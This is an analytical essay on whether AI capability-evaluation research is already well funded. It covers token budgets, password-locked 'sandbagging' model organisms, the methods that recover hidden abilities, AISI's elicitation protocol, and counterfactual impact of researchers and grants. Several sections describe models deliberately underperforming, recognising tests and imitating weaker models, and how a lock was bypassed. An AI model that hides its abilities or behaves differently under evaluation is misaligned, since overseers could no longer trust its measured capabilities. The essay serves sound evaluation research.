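An experiment with token budgets shows that a model can do more than an earlier test recorded, but not how much ability is still hidden. Researchers have tried to address this by training a model to do badly on a task unless the prompt contains a password. They use the password to measure what the model can really do, then apply an elicitation method without the password and see how much of the ability comes back.

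*The Elicitation Game* (2025) compared several methods on models of this kind, including some with a tougher lock that scrambles the model's internal processing when the password is missing. Prompting recovered the hidden ability on multiple-choice questions, even from models with the tougher lock, but activation steering, which pushes the model's internal signals in a chosen direction as it runs, did not. When the task was to write code, only fine-tuning worked against the tougher lock. Combining methods seemed to help, but the paper recommends fine-tuning whenever evaluators have the necessary access.

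*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest set up at AISI with researchers from FAR.AI and Anthropic. One team prepared five models, some of which concealed abilities, and the other tried to identify which ones. Prompting was unreliable, but fine-tuning on a single correct example of the test task restored full performance in every model that had been concealing abilities.

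The example had to come from the same task. Training on other tasks did not work, and neither did training the model not to refuse. The result on refusals matters because companies' safety tests often rely on helpful-only models, which are trained not to refuse. Removing refusals is necessary, but in this experiment it did not stop the model from underperforming.

Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026), in *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*, recovered abilities without any further training. A language model processes text through a stack of layers. Tan and colleagues compared a model's internal state when it was answering honestly with its state when it was holding back, and treated the average difference as a direction. They then reset the model's position along that direction at one layer. They scored the result as

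R = (edited accuracy − locked accuracy) / (honest accuracy − locked accuracy)

If a model scores 90 percent when honest, 20 percent when locked and 87 percent after the edit, then R, the share of the lost score that the edit restores, is 67/70, or about 96 percent. The median R in the experiment was also about 96 percent, and the edit recovered the ability in 28 of 33 runs. The choice of layer to edit mattered because later layers could undo an early edit, and a late edit came after the model had already computed its answer.

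The edit failed at every layer against the tougher lock from *The Elicitation Game*. Tan and colleagues got past the lock by inserting the internal record that the password leaves, which restored full performance on all three models they tested.

| Method | *The Elicitation Game* | Taylor and colleagues | Tan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Worked on multiple choice, but not on code with the tougher lock | Unreliable | Not compared |
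| Changing internal signals | Steering failed on multiple choice | Used mainly for detection | Worked in 28 of 33 runs, but failed on the tougher lock |
| Fine-tuning on the test task | The only method that worked on code with the tougher lock | Worked on every model that held back | Not compared |
| Fine-tuning on other tasks | Not reported | Did not work | Not compared |

These results favour fine-tuning, but a real evaluator would have a harder job. Tan and colleagues needed examples of the model answering honestly to find the direction, and their second method needed the password. An evaluator would have neither if a model underperformed deliberately without being trained or told to. Tan and colleagues also tested only small models, on multiple-choice science questions.

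Taylor and colleagues used examples written by a stronger model. When the model being tested is the best in the world, no stronger model exists, so human experts would have to write the examples, and for some dangerous tasks there may be no expert who can. Taylor and colleagues also warn that models trained to perform well only when given a password may be easier to unlock than models whose own goals lead them to underperform.

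Fine-tuning sometimes raised the scores of models that were not hiding capabilities. This made it harder to identify the models that were, but it also showed that ordinary models can have an elicitation gap that a little training would reduce.

### AISI's protocol

By mid-2025 AISI regarded elicitation as inconsistent and partly a craft. Its *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* describes a checklist that staff developed over two months so that different teams could compare and repeat each other's work. Before an experiment, researchers set a baseline, decide how they will analyse the results and run a small pilot. They use one set of tasks to improve the setup and a separate set for the final score.

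Among other steps on the checklist, researchers find and fix glaring failures, make sure the model has suitable tools, and try the prompting techniques that might help. They also report what failed, in a standard format, so that colleagues do not repeat it. AISI introduced these reports to share knowledge among its own staff, but they could also support an argument that a model lacks a capability.

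The protocol also matches elicitation to what particular attackers could do. A criminal without technical skills might write a good prompt but not build a team of agents, while a better-equipped group could afford the expertise and computing power. AISI cites research in which elicitation improved models as much as training them with 5 to 20 times more compute would have.

A checklist makes weak elicitation less likely, but it does not show how much ability an evaluation has missed. AISI's later work on budgets comes closer to showing this. AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether a larger budget still lets a model complete harder tasks. Evaluators would then have a rule for when to stop, at least for tokens.

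### Models that know they are being tested

A rule like that assumes the model performs as well as it can. Taylor and colleagues cite evidence that leading models can recognise tests, behave differently during them and imitate weaker models. If a model deliberately underperformed, its score might stay flat as the budget grew, and the evaluator would mistake this for the limit of the model's ability.

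The experiments with hidden abilities suggest that fine-tuning offers some protection. But evaluators can check a method only against abilities they already know how to bring out, and Redwood points out that a model might have others that nobody can bring out. The model might also underperform in the experiment meant to detect underperformance. Any bound on its abilities therefore rests partly on separate evidence that it is not holding back, and a larger token budget cannot provide that evidence.

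### What the budget experiments imply for the third premise

Supporters of the saturation argument can cite this work, in which existing buyers found a flaw in their own methods and paid to correct it. A government institute and a commercial firm did the work together and published it about four months after the models that made it necessary. The runs cost little. AISI followed up with six other benchmarks and a theory of why the curves rise. It says that leading AI companies have begun to share its practice of testing at several budgets. OpenAI's plot of hacking success against tokens is an example.

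The flaw was also simple to fix, since evaluators only had to let the runs continue. Joelbkr and colleagues call the general point already clear to experts but widely under-appreciated, so experts knew it before most published scores reflected it. AISI thinks the usual caps were adequate for most models before November 2025, so evaluators may not have been negligent. But they have to keep checking their methods as models change, and companies have little commercial reason to do this for safety tests.

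Budgets are also the easiest part of elicitation to study, because an evaluator can buy more tokens without any new ideas. McFadyen and colleagues used one simple scaffold and no fine-tuning, and they describe their gains as a conservative lower bound. Fine-tuning did best in the experiments with hidden abilities, but those mostly used older or smaller models and tasks with clear right answers. None of these studies measured how much fine-tuning on a dangerous task would raise a current leading model's score.

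So the third premise now holds fairly well for token budgets in cybersecurity, where AISI and Irregular have done the work and the companies have begun to follow. It is much weaker for fine-tuning, for biology and for models that might deliberately underperform. Closing those gaps requires skilled people and access to unreleased models more than it requires tokens. In biology, it also requires experts willing to write correct examples of how to do dangerous tasks.

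## What one more researcher or grant would add

The last premise of the saturation argument is that where buyers already pay for the needed work, an extra researcher or grant mostly duplicates or displaces it. A large budget doesn't make this true. If a hospital has enough money for ten more nurses but can't find anyone to hire, the next nurse adds a great deal. How much a new researcher adds to AI evaluation likewise depends on what would have happened without her.

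### What happens to the runner-up

Suppose a researcher takes a job that the employer would otherwise have given to the next candidate. She displaces him, so the employer gains only the difference between them. But he then takes another job, and whatever he achieves there is also a result of her decision. Her net addition is roughly

N = W − p(W′ − E)

where W is the value of her work, p is the chance that someone else would have done it anyway, W′ is the value of that person's version, and E is the value of what that person does instead. If nobody else would have done the work, p is 0 and all of it is an addition. If someone equally good would certainly have done it, and now does nothing useful, N is 0. (To compare two careers, she would work out N for each.)

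E depends on whether posts or people are scarce. If there are more good candidates than posts, the runner-up probably leaves the field, so E is low. If there are unfilled posts, the runner-up takes one of them, and E is nearly as high as W′. In that case, the newcomer adds almost one full person's work to the field whichever job she takes, although the extra work may be done at a different organisation from hers.

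### A company, an institute and a desk at home

A researcher who joins an AI company's evaluation team is the most likely of the three to displace someone. The company needs test results for every major release and can afford them, so it would probably have filled the post without her. She can still add something if she acts differently than the runner-up would have. For example, she might argue for another week of elicitation when a model is just below a danger threshold, or for publishing the token budget and the failed attempts. But the company decides what to publish, and the dispute over OpenAI's dismissals in October suggests staff who talk to outside evaluators may be taking a risk.

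The value of one more government researcher differs between Britain and the United States. AISI's budget is growing, so a new researcher there is less likely to take a post from someone else, and much of what she learned about methods would reach outsiders. CAISSI has far fewer posts, and the bill to establish it in law would cap the number of technical experts. Her findings there would mostly stay inside the government, but they could still be valuable because the White House has been deciding which models companies may release and needs people who can recognise a weak test.

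An independent researcher who studies evaluation methods isn't filling a job that someone else would otherwise have taken. Her main risk is that another team does the same study first. Someone who set out in late 2025 to measure how token budgets affect hacking scores would have found in March 2026 that AISI and Irregular had already published an answer. Her study would have been a replication, which has some value but much less than she had hoped.

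The table applies the formula to all three, with invented figures. It sets W at 1 for everyone, to isolate the effect of displacement.

| Researcher | Chance someone else does the work (p) | Value of their version (W′) | Net addition if posts are scarce (E = 0.2) | Net addition if people are scarce (E = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joins a company | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.34 | 0.91 |
| Joins a government institute | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.58 | 1.00 |
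| Works independently on method | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.92 | 0.98 |

If posts are scarce, the independent researcher adds almost three times as much as the one at the company. If people are scarce, all three add about the same, and the choice depends on W, which varies a lot in practice. The company's evaluator can use helpful-only models and see what her colleagues tried and abandoned, while the independent researcher can do neither but can publish everything she finds.

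Companies have started to pay for some independent work. Help Net Security's *OpenAI opens applications for an external AI safety research fellowship* (2026) describes a programme that runs from September 2026 to February 2027 and lists safety evaluation among its priorities. Fellows receive a stipend, computing support and mentoring, and each should produce something substantial, such as a paper or a benchmark. They don't get access to OpenAI's internal systems, so they can probably study token budgets more easily than what OpenAI's own safety tests missed.

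### Whether people are scarcer than money

Coefficient Giving, a major funder of AI safety, thinks people are now scarcer than money. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that the funder committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024, then $351 million in 2025, and expects to pass $1 billion in 2026. Coefficient Giving says there are more promising projects than people to work on them, and it encourages the organisations it funds to offer higher salaries. Its *Project Tailwind*, a call for people to found new AI safety organisations, describes top talent as the bottleneck.

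These statements cover AI safety as a whole, and people who can found an institution are rarer than people who can run a test, so a junior applicant could still face stiff competition for an evaluation job. But METR's staff has grown more slowly than its donations, which is consistent with a shortage of people. If people are scarce, the fourth premise is wrong about most capable researchers, including many who join companies, because the runner-up for the job moves to another useful one.

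The premise is a stronger argument against grants. When every good researcher already has an offer, a grant mainly moves someone from one job to another, so its value is the difference between what that person would achieve in each job. Moving a skilled evaluator from product benchmarks to research on elicitation could achieve a lot, but moving her from METR to a similar nonprofit would achieve very little. A small donor also has to consider whether Coefficient Giving would have funded the same project. Coefficient Giving says staff time is the main limit on what it can do, so it might not have funded even a good project. A donor who knows a researcher's work well can therefore add something by funding a project that a large funder hasn't had time to assess.

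### Two calls for proposals

Coefficient Giving's earlier grants give some idea of what money for evaluation buys. In November 2023 the funder, then called Open Philanthropy, invited proposals for benchmarks that would test AI agents on difficult real-world tasks. It expected to give each project between $300,000 and $3 million, and closed the call in July 2024 after granting $25 million.

Every project funded from the $25 million had to produce a benchmark. The rules excluded proposals to design better agents and test them on existing benchmarks, and gave the paper that introduced ReAct, now a common scaffold for evaluations, as an example of ineligible work. They also excluded randomised trials of how AI affects people's work. Inability arguments depend on both kinds of research. Requiring benchmarks was defensible in 2023, when very few tested agents on anything difficult.

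The call's benchmarks included Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, and LAB-Bench, which covers laboratory biology. The British and American government institutes used both when they tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. This is decent evidence that the grants added something, since two public bodies with their own budgets chose tests that a donor had paid for. Without the grants, they might have built substitutes, but probably later. The benefit did not last long, though, because by early 2025 a newer version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet had reached or passed human level in two of five LAB-Bench categories.

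The second call, which closed in April 2025, was broader. Coefficient Giving asked for harder benchmarks on catastrophic risks, but also for research on the science of evaluation and for better ways to give outsiders access to models. Open Philanthropy's *Improving capability evaluations for AI governance* offered between $200,000 and $5 million per grant. Some of the questions in the call go to the centre of the elicitation problem:

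- How much does each extra unit of effort on prompts, scaffolds or fine-tuning add to a score?
- How large an improvement in these techniques should make a developer test an old model again?
- Can fine-tuning reliably correct for a model that underperforms on purpose?

A week before the deadline, a member of the funder's staff posted *Evals projects I’d like to see, and a call to apply*. The funder had received many strong proposals for new benchmarks, but the staff member saw "lots of low-hanging fruit" in the science of evaluation and in outside access, and was most excited about access. The post gave personal views and was meant to attract applicants, so its writer had a reason to stress how much remained to be done. Still, the writer worked for the funder, which had seen the proposals. The funder may also have partly caused the imbalance, since its previous call had rewarded people only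 for learning to build benchmarks.

Other buyers have since done some of the work on the staff member's list. AISI did part of the work on measuring how computing power and other enhancements affect scores, through its experiments on token budgets. Teams at AISI and elsewhere have hidden a model's abilities to see which techniques recover them, and AISI has released tools for better statistics in tests of agents. A donor who funded these projects in 2025 would have produced some results perhaps a year earlier than the government did. Early results are useful because models change every few months, but they add less than results nobody else would have produced.

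The same list has ideas that a government or company is less likely to take up. The staff member wanted someone to measure the gap between what the leading companies can elicit and what outsiders can. No company has much reason to help, because the answer could embarrass it or reveal its methods. Another idea was a bounty for anyone who beats a published score. This would test an inability argument unusually directly, because the developer is in effect predicting that nobody will do much better, and the donor would pay only if someone did. The list also includes technical ways to let outsiders fine-tune a model without seeing its weights, which would be especially useful because fine-tuning worked so well in the experiments with hidden abilities.

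Open Philanthropy redirected late proposals to its general call on AI governance. Its page for the second call doesn't list the winners, so outsiders cannot tell from it how much money went to work on methods and how much to more benchmarks.

By 2026 Coefficient Giving had shifted its emphasis towards large grants to organisations. It gave Epoch AI $68 million over three years, partly to expand its benchmarking. Epoch AI received $22.7 million in October, which is a third of that total and probably the first year's payment. Coefficient Giving also gave Redwood Research more than $70 million over two years, and $160 million to Resolution, a new organisation for alignment research. None of the grants in Coefficient Giving's September update is specifically for elicitation methods, although Redwood has written about them and could spend some of its grant on them. A donor's total budget can therefore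 grow roughly sixfold in two years while a small subject within it stays about as neglected as before.

### How researchers divide their effort

Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) sorts a year of research into agendas. For each agenda, it lists papers and posts and estimates how many people work on it full time. The table compares four of its evaluation categories with three other lines of research.

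| Research agenda | Outputs listed | Estimated full-time staff |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks on current models to expose bad behaviour | 57 | 100+ |
| Capability evaluations | 34 | 100+ |
| Tests for deliberate underperformance | 9 | 10–50 |
| Tests of skills relevant to weapons of mass destruction | 6 | 10–50 |
| Reverse engineering of models' inner workings | 33 | 100–200 |
| AI control (getting safe work from a model that may be hostile) | 22 | 5–50 |
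| Unlearning (removing dangerous knowledge from a model) | 18 | 10–50 |

Capability evaluation has at least twice as many people as the highest estimate for AI control or unlearning, and Arb Research lists the field's funders as "basically everyone". Under the usual formula, an extra person adds less in a larger field, which supports the saturation argument. But about as many people work on reverse engineering models, and more than 500 work on training models to behave well, so capability evaluation is not clearly the most crowded part of AI safety. The *Shallow Review*'s online edition counts 183 papers across all twelve kinds of evaluation.

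Judging by their titles, only two of the 34 outputs are mainly about elicitation, or drawing out a model's abilities: *The Elicitation Game* and a paper on using attacks that tamper with a model to test it more rigorously. Another argues that companies should run safety tests on the most capable versions of their models. The others include tests of particular behaviours, a study of programmers' productivity, a list of open problems and an announcement of a grant programme. If staff were divided in the same proportions as the outputs, about 6% would be working on elicitation.

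That estimate is very crude. Some of the nine outputs on deliberate underperformance are also about recovering hidden abilities, and companies do a lot of elicitation without publishing it. Arb Research spent only about two hours on each entry and left out general capability evaluations and most work on misuse. The number of people who test models is therefore certainly higher, and the share who study elicitation could be higher or lower. The review also predates AISI's experiments with larger budgets. It is good evidence that a lot of work is done under the name "capability evaluation" and very little of it is elicitation research, but it is poor evidence for any exact ratio.

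Governments and companies also fund other kinds of safety research. AISI's £27 million programme for alignment research has backing from Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. Very few people in AI safety believe that alignment research is saturated, so interest from rich buyers does not show that evaluation is saturated either.

### What 53 specialists would fund

*Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) asked researchers to rate 105 areas of work on making AI reliable and secure. Of the 515 people invited, 53 rated at least one area between December 2024 and March 2025. Respondents chose the subjects they knew and rated their agreement with two statements about each area on a scale from 1 to 5. The first, on importance, was that solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm, defined as more than 100 deaths or $10 billion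 in damage. The second, on tractability, was that an extra $10 million over two years would lead to significant, measurable progress.

O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two averages to get a score for "promise", with a maximum of 25.

| Research area | Importance | Tractability | Promise | People rating it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting which abilities appear as models grow | 5.00 | 4.25 | 21.25 | 3–4 |
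| Tests of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear skills | 4.67 | 4.33 | 20.22 | 3 |
| Tests of hacking skills | 4.50 | 4.25 | 19.13 | 4 |
| Finding hidden or unmeasured abilities | 4.38 | 4.25 | 18.59 | 16 |
| Evaluation methodology and metrics | 4.14 | 4.20 | 17.40 | 14–15 |

Evaluation in general ranked very highly. Six of the ten highest-scoring areas were about improving tests for dangerous abilities, and O'Brien and colleagues concluded that this work was still underfunded relative to its importance. A supporter of the saturation argument could accept all of this, because the ranking leaves out neglectedness. Childhood vaccination would also score highly, even though governments already pay for it.

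The omission is a little less serious than it looks, since the statement on tractability was about *additional* money. A respondent who thought a field already had all it could use should have disagreed that another $10 million would achieve much. But a five-point scale can hide large differences, because someone who expects $10 million to bring modest but measurable progress in one area and transform another could choose "strongly agree" for both.

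The ranking also puts tests for particular dangers above methodology, but the difference is too small to justify favouring more benchmarks over better methods. Only three people rated the tests of chemical and biological skills. If one importance rating and one tractability rating had each been a point lower, the area's score would have fallen to 17.33, just below methodology's. About 15 people rated methodology, and it had the second-lowest variance of any area. Finding hidden abilities, which includes work on deliberate underperformance, received the most ratings and scored higher still.

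Accounting for neglectedness could easily reverse the order. The promise score for chemical and biological tests is only about 16 percent higher than the one for methodology. If those tests received even twice as much money as methodology, dividing each score by its funding would put methodology well ahead. The scores are too imprecise for this calculation to settle the order, but it shows how much the order depends on funding data that the survey didn't collect.

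Most of the people O'Brien and colleagues invited had written papers in the areas on the list, so many were probably rating their own subjects. Only one said they worked mainly for a government. The answers are also almost two years old. Five of the 31 respondents who favoured work on anticipating dangerous abilities said the main obstacle was a lack of money to pay top researchers. Coefficient Giving's annual spending on AI safety has since roughly tripled, so that complaint is probably less true now.

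### If no test can prove an upper bound

Even if good elicitation research is scarce, more of it might not achieve much. Barnett and Thiergart argue that evaluations can't establish the upper limit of a model's capabilities. If they're right, a hundred more researchers would find more ways to raise a model's score but still wouldn't know how many remained.

But a safety case about misuse only has to cover what likely attackers could do, and the second call's stated goal was similarly limited to "reliable upper bounds on AI agent performance within available budgets". Research can steadily improve such estimates, for instance by showing how quickly scores rise with spending.

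More effort also helps when a model does have a dangerous ability. Coefficient Giving wanted tests that could "rule in" a serious risk, meaning that a high score would be convincing evidence that a model could cause serious harm. One success is enough for this, so researchers don't have to prove a negative. A researcher who finds an ability that the developer missed has made a definite contribution, even if other abilities remain hidden.

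Failure could be informative too. The staff member who wrote the list of projects would have welcomed research that showed only how hard certain claims are to support. If several good teams tried to estimate the elicitation gap for biology and their answers differed widely, regulators would have a reason to stop accepting inability arguments in that field and demand safeguards instead.

The objection still mostly holds for abilities that nobody has thought of. One respondent told O'Brien and colleagues that researchers might detect abilities they already suspect, but would find unexpected ones much harder to detect. The objection also mostly holds for abilities that a model hides well. In both cases, extra money for elicitation buys less than it does for testing what a known kind of attacker could do with a cooperative model.

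### If nothing obliges companies to act

Some critics think a better measurement is worthless unless someone has to act on it. *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* argues roughly this, and a recent case gives the view some support. OpenAI gave its models high danger ratings for hacking but still sold access to them, with safeguards. More precise measurements of those abilities might not have changed what OpenAI did.

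Coefficient Giving based its case for evaluation partly on companies' promises to take steps such as pausing training if their models reach a certain level of ability. It noted that 16 companies had signed safety commitments at a 2024 summit in Seoul. Voluntary promises are weak support for that case, because a company can revise them when keeping them becomes expensive.

But evaluation results have changed what companies do, even when no law required it. Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview off general sale because of its abilities, and OpenAI replaced a version of GPT-6.2 Astra after SecureBio found a weakness in it. A danger rating that doesn't stop a release can still determine which safeguards the company adds and which customers get access first. In these cases, an evaluation that understated the model's risks would have led to a worse decision.

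Some of the research would also be more useful if done early. If nobody develops the methods before the Illinois audits begin in 2028, the first auditors will have to use whatever exists. A weak method could then become the accepted standard, and companies that had built their procedures around it would resist changing it.

This reply holds only if the rules are adopted and regulators enforce them. Someone who could be equally effective as an evaluator or as an advocate for such rules should probably choose advocacy, as long as binding requirements remain rarer than tests. But few people are equally good at both. A statistician who gives up research on small samples to lobby legislators may well do less for either evaluation or regulation.

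### If better elicitation speeds up AI

Elicitation research gets models to do more, so it could help companies build stronger products sooner. Unlike the other two objections, this one implies that extra work might do harm and that a shortage of it could be good.

Open Philanthropy considered whether its first call for proposals might accelerate dangerous AI and decided that the benefits outweighed the risk. The call also barred proposals for better agents, which kept its money away from the research most likely to help developers directly. The second call invited studies of scaffolds and fine-tuning, which again raised the risk of funding that kind of research.

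In the comments on *Evals projects I'd like to see, and a call to apply*, one reader worried that measuring the effect of these techniques would do a lot to advance AI, and saw no obvious limit to how much they could improve a model. The reader suggested a safer experiment: take an old model, apply each technique in the order people discovered it, and record how the model's best performance rose over time. This would show how much performance developers tend to miss at release, and it would not improve any current model.

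The person who replied, apparently the staff member, welcomed the idea but pointed out that experiments on the newest models reveal more about how well those models can perform. They also doubted that researchers outside the leading companies would accelerate AI much, and suggested that these researchers could keep their methods private.

AISI's later results support the preference for studying new models. Someone who had studied token budgets only on an old model would have concluded that small budgets were adequate, which was false for newer models.

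Outsiders would plausibly add little to AI progress, since the companies have more computing power, better access and a strong commercial reason to do this work already. But this is in tension with the claim that outside research is badly needed. If the companies already know what an outsider would discover, the discovery is valuable only because it informs others. These include regulators and independent evaluators, but also weaker AI developers and people who want to misuse models.

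Keeping the method private reduces that danger, but it also recreates the secrecy that makes companies' own safety tests so hard to check. A partial solution is to publish the size of an effect without explaining how to produce it. AISI could report that hacking scores keep rising up to 50 million tokens without telling an attacker anything useful, except that using more tokens helps. A new fine-tuning method that brings out a model's skill with pathogens is different, because the technique itself is dangerous. The researcher could share it with government institutes and a few trusted evaluators, who need it most.

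Work on token budgets, statistics and comparisons between published scores carries little risk of accelerating AI development, and governments are already paying for some of it. Fine-tuning models for dangerous skills is scarcer and riskier. A donor who wants to fund it should probably choose a team that can keep its work secret and has an arrangement with a government institute, which rules out most newcomers who work alone.
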